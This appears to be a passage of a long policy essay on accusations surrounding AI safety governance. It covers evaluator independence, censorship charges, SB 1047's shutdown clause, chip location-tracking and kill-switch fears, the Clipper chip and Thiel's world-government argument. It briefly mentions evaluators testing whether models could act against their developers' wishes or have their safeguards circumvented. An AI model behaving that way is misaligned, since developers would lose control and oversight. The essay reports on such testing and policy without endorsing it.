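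Some of METR's money also comes indirectly from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investors. Gyges points out that METR has received $10 million from a RAND programme that Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving funded. Coefficient's former chief, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR also lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is largely a vehicle for Tallinn's donations. *Safety Blob* is therefore right that some investors in AI companies also support an organisation that assesses those companies.

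Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the tacit understanding that it would reach METR, but admits being unable to prove it. This is a small, plausible conspiracy theory, though an open grant competition with few qualified applicants could have produced the same result.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people in the White House and the industry think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. One of the main outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. People in the field reasonably reply that it has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to the work, but this doesn't make METR more independent.

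If these critics are right, METR is too weak or too friendly to make Anthropic do anything it doesn't want to do, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that METR will dictate what Anthropic's models say. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) claims less for evaluators than either camp does. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because the science is young and companies seldom make standard claims that an outsider could check.

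### Two things called safety

The censorship charge is easier to believe because technology companies use "safety" to describe two kinds of work. On social media, "trust and safety" teams write and enforce rules about harassment, hate speech and false claims. At an AI company, safety also includes testing whether a model could help make a weapon, break into a network or act against its developers' wishes. People who resent the rules about speech can still want these tests.

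Safety measures and content restrictions sometimes overlap. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus is following a rule about content, even though the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. Evaluators also study subjects close to politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, measured how well chatbots could change people's opinions on hundreds of political issues. They did not tell the chatbots which opinions to hold, but a suspicious reader might wonder why a security institute was studying political persuasion.

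Critics are also right that chatbots have had political leanings. David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots for *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) and found that most gave left-of-centre answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, showed a weakness in such tests: models often answer differently when they can reply freely instead of having to pick an option. A more vivid example came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini model drew America's founders and German soldiers of 1943 as people of various races. Google apologised and stopped the model from generating pictures of people for several months.

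Google made those choices itself, with no outside evaluator involved. The episode shows that a handful of companies can shape what millions of people read and see, which is the best reason for the concern in *Safety Blob*. It also gives people who worry about slant a reason to want outsiders to inspect models, provided they trust the inspectors.

Critics' complaints about official pressure on speech have a factual basis. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) describes a months-long campaign to make Facebook, Google and Amazon suppress posts, videos and books. It says that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies in response by the end of 2021. This is a partisan account by the committee's Republican majority, but Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, supported part of it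 in a letter to the committee in August 2024. He wrote that senior officials had repeatedly pressed his company to remove material about COVID-19, including jokes, and that the pressure was wrong. He also said that the decisions to remove posts had been the company's own.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether such pressure was legal, so it is wrong to say that it cleared the Biden administration or that it found censorship. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals had sued the administration in a case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. In June 2024 the court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that government pressure caused the restrictions on their posts or was likely to do so again. The three dissenters thought one of the individuals had standing and would probably win.

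The pressure on the platforms was mostly private, which suggests that disclosure would help. The Senate Commerce Committee recommends openness about what federal agencies tell private companies. Supporters of AI evaluation could accept that without giving up much, since a public log would show whether an official who asked what a model can output about viruses had also asked how it describes the president.

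### The "woke AI" order as control of speech

Trump's July 2025 order prompted the same accusation from the other side. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist it, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the campaign against "woke AI" a civil liberties nightmare. They argued that the government was using its contracts to make private companies change what their chatbots say.

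The order's defenders can reply that it covers only what federal agencies buy, and that any customer may set requirements for what it buys. The order also states that it is not meant to regulate models sold to the public, and it lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their instructions to the model. But a company that trains one model for everybody may find it cheapest to make every copy meet the government's requirements. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government may not use the conditions on a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. It is unsettled whether a similar limit applies to a language model.

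The order's idea of neutrality is also one-sided. It singles out only diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens reliable AI. A company that wanted to keep a federal contract would know to check answers on those subjects first, and could be much less careful about a slant in the government's favour.

Missouri went further than the federal order in July 2025, when its attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta explain why chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey's office had led the lawsuit against the Biden administration for pressuring companies over speech. If it is censorship for an official to pressure a company about posts on vaccines, it is also censorship to pressure one about its chatbot's opinion of a president.

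Both the order and Bailey's letters were public, so calling them government control of speech does not require a conspiracy theory.

### What the new names achieved

Both institutes survived, which is one sign of legitimacy. An administration that had come to see "safety" as a partisan word might well have cut funding for a body called the AI Safety Institute. No pollster seems to have asked whether the public trusts either institute more under its new name.

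The British government conceded less to critics. Kyle separated the two meanings of safety by saying that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and he did not accuse anyone of censorship. His promise that the work would not change implies that bias had never been a large part of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, still objected to the exclusion of bias, which can do harm when a model helps decide who gets a job or a benefit.

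Lutnick fully conceded the charge but gave no example of anything the American institute had censored. Its published tests from late 2024, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covered biology, hacking and software development. The Claude tests also measured how easily users could get around the model's safeguards, which was the closest either set of tests came to regulating content.

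CAISI began evaluating the political content of chatbots only after the government had renamed it with the aim of ending censorship. In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison, a finding that is useful to buyers.

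Renaming the evaluation bodies did not end the accusation. By September 2026, Hemingway and the Foundation for Freedom Online were directing it at advocates of AI rules and at METR, which has no regulatory power. Instead of renaming its evaluators, a government that wanted to answer the charge could bar them by law from assessing lawful political opinions, and publish every test they run. That would also bind later officials, who may have different opinions about which chatbots are biased.

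## Shutdown requirements and chip tracking called kill switches and spyware

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to keep the ability to shut them down. Opponents warned that it would put a kill switch into open models, which anyone can download and run, and that it would send developers to jail. The accuracy of these claims depends on the version of the bill, but they are easier to check than claims about an evaluator's motives because the legislature published every version.

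### Four versions of a "full shutdown"

As introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others of similar ability. Before training such a model, a developer had to either rule out dangerous capabilities or be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the possession "of a person", which could be any individual, company or group. Wiener presumably meant the developer, but the wording could also cover copies on other people's computers.

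On that reading, no developer could have released an open model and complied. An open model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who downloads it can run it offline and remove any switch the developer built in. So the requirement would in practice have forbidden the open release of any covered model that the developer couldn't certify as safe, which is a more serious objection than the idea of a switch hidden in the file.

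Legislators rewrote the definition several times that year.

| Version of SB 1047 | What a "full shutdown" had to stop | Perjury penalty |
|---|---|---|
| February, as introduced | The model and all copies and derivatives on machines held by "a person" | Yes |
| Early June | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster's operator, except under standard licences that nobody negotiates | Yes |
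| After the June committee amendments | Training, the covered model, and derivatives that the developer controls | Yes |
| After the August amendments | Training, and any covered model or derivative that the developer controls | No |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the shutdown requirement had caused "constant consternation for the open-source community". Its June amendments exempted derivative models outside the developer's control and let developers put the off switch in the hardware that runs a model rather than in the model itself. The committee said that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

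The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, found a gap in the new wording. In a letter to Wiener of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), its chief legal officer pointed out that the wording exempted derivatives outside the developer's control but not the covered model itself. He was right, but the gap was smaller than he implied, because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so a copy that a stranger had downloaded was already exempt. The later text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, closes the gap by specifying "a covered model controlled by a developer".

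In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, an open letter of 1 July to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, Wiener (2024) called the phrase "kill switch" "evocative but misleading". He believed that his bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled, and wrote that recent amendments had made this "crystal clear". But the February definition doesn't support "never", and the text was not crystal clear until August.

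By then, however, Wiener was right about the substance. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected in a letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' website that the bill would make developers "add kill switches to their AI systems". He answered that the shutdown requirement ended once a model left the developer's possession (Wiener, 2024, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*).

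Government officials could not have shut a model down themselves. Developers had to write down in advance when they would do so, and the August text required them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The June text allowed the attorney general to ask a court for a shutdown after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Andreessen Horowitz warned that businesses could lose access to a model if the attorney general "orders" a shutdown, without mentioning that a court would have to grant it.

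The firm also argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch as easily as regulators could. This is a good argument against putting a remote shutdown command in other people's copies of a model, but a poor one against requiring a company to be able to turn off its own servers, because any company that runs servers can already do that and has to guard the controls.

Lofgren's other worry, that developers would stop releasing open models, applied even without the shutdown requirement. Even the August text forbade a developer to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause mass casualties or comparable harm. A company that can't control what strangers do with its weights might decide not to publish them. Critics who blamed a kill switch for this had identified a real drawback of the bill but attributed it to the wrong provision.

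### The threat of jail

Until August, the bill included a criminal penalty for developers, but only for lying. The February version required a certification under penalty of perjury, which expanded "the scope of the crime of perjury", according to the official summary at the front of the bill.

Y Combinator went much further, warning in a passage that Wiener quotes that developers might be imprisoned "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". No version of the bill allowed this. Perjury requires a person to swear to something they know to be false, so an honest forecast that turns out wrong isn't perjury. Andreessen Horowitz made a narrower claim on its website, in *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new regulator could send a developer to jail. That was accurate at the time, provided the misrepresentation was deliberate.

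In its August letter, the firm defended the broader worry, arguing that executives would have to swear to matters of judgement, such as how much harm a model might cause, and might fear prosecution for leaving out some remote danger. A prosecutor would struggle to win such a case, but cautious lawyers could still have told their clients to list every conceivable risk, and regulators would learn very little from such a certificate.

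Wiener had a good reply to the jail claim, but he still removed its basis. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* announced the "elimination of penalty of perjury" and said there would be no new criminal liability. These changes made even the narrow form of the claim false.

Outdated versions of the charge presumably kept circulating. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) lists "potential imprisonment" and the use of a kill switch among the penalties for failing to certify a model. It quotes a test of "hazardous capability" that the June amendments removed, so anyone who relied on the letter later that summer was arguing against an outdated version of the bill.

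None of these letters alleged a secret plan. They mostly misread or overstated a public text, and the phrase "kill switch" encouraged this by suggesting that somebody else controls the switch. Wiener's replies may not have helped his legitimacy with sceptics, because he told them more than once that a fear was baseless and then amended the wording that had caused it. The amendments improved the text, but a suspicious reader could conclude that he had made it match his assurances only under pressure.

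### After the veto

Both houses passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. His main objection was to basing the rules on a model's size and cost, rather than to the shutdown clause. He argued that such rules could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models in riskier uses might be just as dangerous.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without a shutdown requirement. While the legislature was considering the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee stressed that, "unlike SB 1047", the bill would not require them to keep that ability.

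The industry's main federal proposals in late 2026, Anthropic's leaked bill and Amodei's November outline, dealt with blocking dangerous models, which doesn't guarantee that a developer can stop one that is already running. The conservative and liberal focus groups in summer 2026 still supported a shutdown switch, so the idea seems to have kept some support after the bill that made it notorious failed.

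The Chip Security Act, another bill that Congress considered in 2026, mentions a kill switch only in a clause that disclaims it.

### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

Smugglers can buy AI chips for a permitted country and send them on to China. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some means of detecting this. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several: periodic audits on site, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, "ping-based location verification", or something else that the department approves. Only the ping requires anything of the chip itself. It would work roughly like this:

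1. A trusted organisation sets up a "landmark" server at a known place.
2. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it stores, and returns the signature.
4. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from that chip.

The random number is new each time, so nobody can answer with a recording. The clock then sets a limit on distance, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

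maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away.

The chip is normally closer than the limit, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If signing took 2 milliseconds, the signal could have travelled for only 8 milliseconds, and the limit would fall to 800 km. Radio and satellite signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so an inspector who couldn't rule them out would have to use a limit of 1,500 km, which still excludes Hong Kong.

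An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be, while a slow one could mean smuggling or a congested network. A failed check is a reason to send an inspector, not proof of smuggling. The most promising way for a smuggler to defeat the check would be to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server, so the method is only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key.

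Each successful ping shows that a particular chip is switched on, connected to a network and somewhere inside a circle. Using several servers would narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap, and a server in the same city might narrow it to about 100 km. The exchange doesn't give a street address or require the chip to report who is using it or what it is calculating. But a log of replies kept over several years would show when a data centre had gone offline, which its owner might prefer to keep private.

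### From a location check to an off switch

A chip can be disabled remotely only if it accepts a shutdown command or is designed to stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run. A location check requires neither feature, but remote disabling and location checks both rely on a secret key and on firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. A manufacturer could connect the two with a simple instruction not to start the chip if the location check fails.

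In 2025 at least one American lawmaker wanted to require both location verification and "boot restrictions", which limit whether a chip will start, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. People who feared that chip trackers would become kill switches could therefore point to a published proposal.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer with the text of the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area. The clause is a good reply to the claim that the bill mandates a kill switch.

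The fund, which also sponsored SB 1047, weakens its reply by wrongly adding that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The clause it quotes only establishes that the Act doesn't require a kill switch. Manufacturers could still install one, and officials could still seek one under any other power they have, so a Chinese customer who had been promised a ban could fairly complain.

### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

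Beijing made the kill-switch charge against an existing chip, the H20, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese data centres to comply with American export controls. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia in July 2025, after the United States lifted its restrictions on the chip. The regulator claimed to have information about a backdoor and demanded documents, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

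The charge had some basis in American intentions, because lawmakers in Washington had been openly discussing trackers. But a proposal to add a feature to future chips is weak evidence that current chips have it, and if anything suggests that they don't. China also stood to benefit from the charge, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The regulator could have strengthened its charge by publishing a technical analysis that other laboratories could repeat.

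Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, replied the week after the summons in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that the company's chips had any of the three and argued that they never should. A kill switch is a single point of failure, so anyone who gains control of it could shut down every machine that has it, and Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI data centres. Governments and companies normally hurry to fix such weaknesses when researchers find them. Reber also rejected a comparison with the feature that lets people erase a stolen phone, because the owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

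His case against a hidden, hardwired kill switch is convincing, but it applies much less to a location check that the buyer knows about and that can't stop the chip. Nvidia's denial is hard to weigh. The company wanted to sell in China without provoking Washington, so it had good reason to make the denial whether or not it was true. But a single well-documented backdoor could have ruined its business abroad.

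Supporters of tracking also say it would help American chip sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, American officials must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese alternatives, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. With checks, it argues, they could safely approve more sales. This is plausible for countries that trust the United States, but it may fail with the buyers most worried about surveillance, who could prefer a slower chip without tracking.

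The chip industry gave conflicting accounts of whether tracking was possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia staff had said in technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) includes both statements. Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account, and he had nothing in writing.

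The company's products give his account some support. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and that could show which country a chip is in. On 30 November 2026 it announced wider export-control programmes. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) linked them to chief executive Jensen Huang's upcoming testimony before Congress. Certain overseas cloud providers would have to verify where their Nvidia chips were (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

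None of this contradicts the 2025 denial, which concerned secret access and remote disabling. But a customer who took "no spyware" to mean that Nvidia would never ask where its chips were might now feel misled. And when an association calls a measure infeasible while a leading member reportedly calls it easy, people have a reason to doubt the association's other technical objections, including good ones.

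The accusation did the bill little visible harm in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*), a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, senators expected to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Banks's office.

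On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the three bills needed to join the defence package. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, so it was still uncertain whether it would include the kill-switch clause.

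Some people who want tracking think the bill is too weak. The blogger Laiba Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" audits would give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrived. The committee's version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. If it chose audits, the measure that Beijing's supporters might call spyware would consist of inspectors visiting warehouses to check chips against a list.

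### The Clipper chip

In his post, Reber cited the Clipper chip, an earlier security device that the American government designed with a key for itself. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls, and the White House announced it on 16 April 1993. Each chip had its own key, and the government would split a copy of that key into two halves and store each half with a different federal agency.

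At the start of a call, the chip transmitted an extra block of data containing that call's encrypted key. Investigators with legal authority could collect and combine the two halves of the chip's own key, decrypt the block and listen. So anyone who said in 1993 that the government was building a backdoor into telephones was right, and the White House had itself publicly described the scheme. But the NSA had classified the cipher, so outside experts couldn't freely examine it.

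In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the protocol. The receiving chip checked the extra block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A computer could generate false blocks until one passed, usually in under an hour. The call would then stay encrypted, but the government's keys would not decrypt it. This flaw helped users escape surveillance, whereas Reber cites flaws in Clipper as evidence that backdoors help malicious outsiders.

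In a Time/CNN poll in early 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after pollsters explained it to them. Few people bought telephones that contained it, and the project ended within about three years.

Critics also suspected that the voluntary chip was a first step towards a compulsory one, which the administration denied. In 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain government documents showing that, before the announcement, the FBI had concluded that such a scheme would work only if the law required it in all encryption products. Congress never passed such a law, but the critics were right that at least one agency had a further aim, which officials had not disclosed when they reassured the public.

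Foreign buyers also have more recent grounds for suspicion than Clipper and Crypto AG. In 2014 journalists published NSA documents, leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, in which staff described intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and planting surveillance devices in it. The agency could do this without the manufacturers' knowledge. Given this history, it is prudent for a Chinese company to ask Nvidia for proof and to doubt whether Nvidia could give a complete answer.

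The precedents are less helpful in predicting what a location check would do. The Clipper key could decrypt a call, while the key in a ping only produces a signature. An official who obtained a copy of the ping key could impersonate the chip but couldn't read its data. It would help buyers of any such device to ask who holds the keys and what each one lets its holder do.

### Designs that a suspicious buyer could check

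A tracker's design could give people reason to trust it beyond its maker's word. Nvidia could give each chip a separate key that only signs location challenges, and publish the full specification. It could also publish the source code of the software that answers those challenges, in a form that lets buyers confirm their chips run it. Nvidia should avoid the secrecy of the Clipper chip, whose cipher was classified.

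The reply's small size is another safeguard. A digital signature can fit into 64 bytes, far too little to carry a company's files. A data centre could put its own filter between the chips and the internet, allow one short reply in a fixed format every few hours, and block everything else. Its engineers would then enforce the limit themselves, which users of contact-tracing apps and smart meters seldom have the equipment or knowledge to do.

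It also matters who runs the server. A buyer in Malaysia may not want its chips to report to a US government server, but might accept one run by a Malaysian university that passes on only whether each chip answered in time. Treaty proposals that rely on chip tracking would need a similar arrangement, because the suspicious buyers there would be governments.

Congress could help by turning the kill-switch clause into the ban its supporters say it already is. It could forbid officials to use the location system to disable chips or collect customers' data, and require a public report on every request for the logs. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but would have to do so publicly.

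Some doubts would remain even then. A secure site that keeps its computers off the internet can't answer pings without giving up some of its isolation, so it would need audits instead. Nvidia also controls the firmware updates for its chips, and a future update could add a function that wasn't in the original. That risk exists with or without the Chip Security Act, though a rule that forces machines to stay connected could make it harder to avoid. No laboratory can prove that a processor with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. A buyer who fears the American government more than it needs the chip could reasonably decide not to buy it, even after examining every published design and finding nothing wrong.

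## International limits on AI called a path to world government

A country can't stop others from building dangerous AI by tracking and limiting its own chips, so many people who fear the technology want limits that apply everywhere. Critics reply that only a world government could enforce such limits, and that nobody could vote it out or escape it. The best known of these critics is Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir.

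### Thiel's argument

In September 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who takes over the world shortly before its end. Recordings leaked, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes what he said. He had already made much of the case in public, in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024. It runs roughly as follows:

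1. Since 1945 people have had real grounds to fear that technology will destroy them, first through nuclear weapons and later through pandemics or AI.
2. Frightened people will give up a great deal for "peace and safety", a phrase Thiel takes from the Bible. He thinks the promise buys far more now than it would have in 1750, when the alternative wasn't the destruction of everything.
3. One country can't keep this promise alone, because a scientist abroad may build whatever it forbids. People therefore turn to a world authority, which would have to watch everyone who could program a dangerous AI.
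4. A world authority would have no rival to restrain it, and its subjects would have nowhere to go. Thiel compares it to "East Germany with no escape".
5. People should worry more about that authority than about the dangers it promises to remove, because hardly anyone is on guard against it.

Thiel adds that even a world state created solely to prevent an AI catastrophe might fail. He can imagine one in which "the AI still goes mad."

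In the religious form of the argument, the world authority is the Antichrist or his instrument, and the Antichrist wins power by constantly talking about Armageddon. Older fiction left his rise to power partly unexplained. In Vladimir Solovyov's 1900 story, a charming humanitarian takes over the world, but it is never clear why everybody submits. Thiel thinks fear of modern weapons would explain it. He said the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and he named Eliezer Yudkowsky, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as "legionnaires".

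The biblical support for this is thin. The verse about "peace and safety" (1 Thessalonians 5:3) warns that destruction will come suddenly while people are saying those words, and it doesn't mention an Antichrist. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, a hostile account based on transcripts, reports Yudkowsky's reply that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations had found Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

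*Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay that Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal *First Things*, in which safety researchers help the Antichrist without knowing it. Thiel doesn't accuse them of plotting, so this isn't a conspiracy theory. Lichtenberg objects that it still prevents debate, because someone who believes that regulators serve the Antichrist has no reason to discuss whether a particular rule is any good.

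### The argument without the Antichrist

None of the five steps requires a belief in prophecy. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar reaches much the same conclusion without appealing to religion, arguing that a moratorium on advanced AI would need a global "police state" able to look into every data centre.

The last step in Thiel's argument is the weakest. He said people should be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". Neglect is a reason to give a danger more thought, but it isn't evidence of how large the danger is. People probably don't neglect this one either, given that the John Birch Society, an American anti-communist group, has campaigned against world government since 1958.

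The choice between risking an AI catastrophe and risking a world government depends on how likely each is. *EA as Antichrist*, a reconstruction of Thiel's views on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists among his premises that the threat from AI "isn't that big" and that a society without growth ends in conflict over a fixed stock of wealth. A reader who shares Thiel's distaste for a world state can still prefer a treaty if they think AI has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out humanity, but would have little reason to if they put the chance at one in ten thousand.

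Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. Palantir sells surveillance software to governments, and Thiel admitted in the lectures that his companies had been "partially co-opted" by the system he fears. As with Sacks, having a financial interest doesn't make Thiel's argument wrong.

### From a warning to a plot

A more popular version appeared in *The New American*, the John Birch Society's magazine, on 14 September 2026, the day Trump called the danger of AI a hoax. Dragu (2026), *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, gives "a Scheme for Control" as the alternative in its headline, and its summary raises the question of whether the warnings are "an excuse for global control".

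Paul Dragu's cover story *AI* (2025), subtitled "The Globalists' Tool for World Government", quotes Thiel at length on how fear of AI could lead to a totalitarian state. Thiel worries that frightened people will build a tyranny they never wanted. Dragu claims that a group he calls the "globalists" wants this tyranny and has worked towards it for decades. In his account, they used climate change and nuclear war as excuses for "global cooperation" and ran the response to COVID-19 as a "malevolent operation".

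Much of his evidence concerns surveillance, and some of it is sound. He cites a 2022 report from the office of the US Director of National Intelligence, which found that American agencies were buying personal data about Americans with few guidelines. He also describes the cameras and compulsory checks that China uses against the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. These cases show that governments will use such tools when they have them, but they don't show a common plan among the governments he lists, some of which are bitter rivals.

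Dragu also says that most people never believed the John Birch Society because globalists controlled the news media and had "programmed" the public to laugh. Keeley warned about this kind of reasoning, which treats disbelief as further proof of the plot. The magazine is also wary of Thiel and advertises its discussion of him with the line "AI meets messianic complex".

Dragu predicted that the UN was almost certain to propose a scheme for "international control over our keyboards". On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A framework for managing risks is very different from control of keyboards, though some readers will think the prediction came true. Guterres had also publicly backed an international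 AI agency in 2023, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes, so Dragu was predicting that he would repeat a position he had already taken.

### The "freedom tag"

The idea of watching every keyboard owes a good deal to the "vulnerable world" paper Bostrom published in 2019 while at Oxford. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn mostly white balls (useful technologies) and grey ones (those with mixed effects), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

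Bostrom considers four ways to survive a black ball. He thinks two of them, holding back dangerous inventions and changing what people want, would help only a little. The other two are "extremely effective preventive policing", to stop individuals, and effective global governance, to stop states from harming one another. To illustrate such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts a human "freedom officer" if somebody seems to be building a weapon. The sketch includes some checks, such as blurred images and supervision of the officers, but no court or parliament that could switch the system off. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers what else the system could be used for.

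Bostrom argues that surveillance and global governance would protect against many black balls, but that the strength of this reason for having them depends on how likely it is that the world is vulnerable. A comment under *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that critics often miss this condition. According to the comment, he calls mass surveillance necessary only if, for example, one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions. Futurism reported that Bostrom spoke at a TED conference of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

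When others retold Bostrom's idea, they tended to drop the condition. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper that did not object to world government, wrote that he "suggested that we implement" the tags. The Organic Prepper, a survivalist website, called his ideas "horrifyingly dystopian". Its article said he argued that mass surveillance "could be" one of the only ways to save humanity, but another site reposted it under Taggart's name with the title *Global Government And Mass Surveillance Needed To Save Humanity, Expert Says*. In the Hoover interview, the host read out Bostrom's line about effective global governance as evidence for Thiel's case.

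Accusers can find a quotation in which an expert recommends total surveillance in both a published paper and a filmed talk. The quotation is fair evidence that a respected scholar took the option seriously, and people who hate the option are entitled to say so. But it is poor evidence of a secret plan, because people don't usually publish plans they want to keep secret. Keeping such papers private would be worse, since a leaked one would look much more like a plot. Writers who explore drastic remedies could state the condition for a remedy in the same sentence as the remedy, so that it is harder to cut from a quotation.

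### What the other proposals would allow

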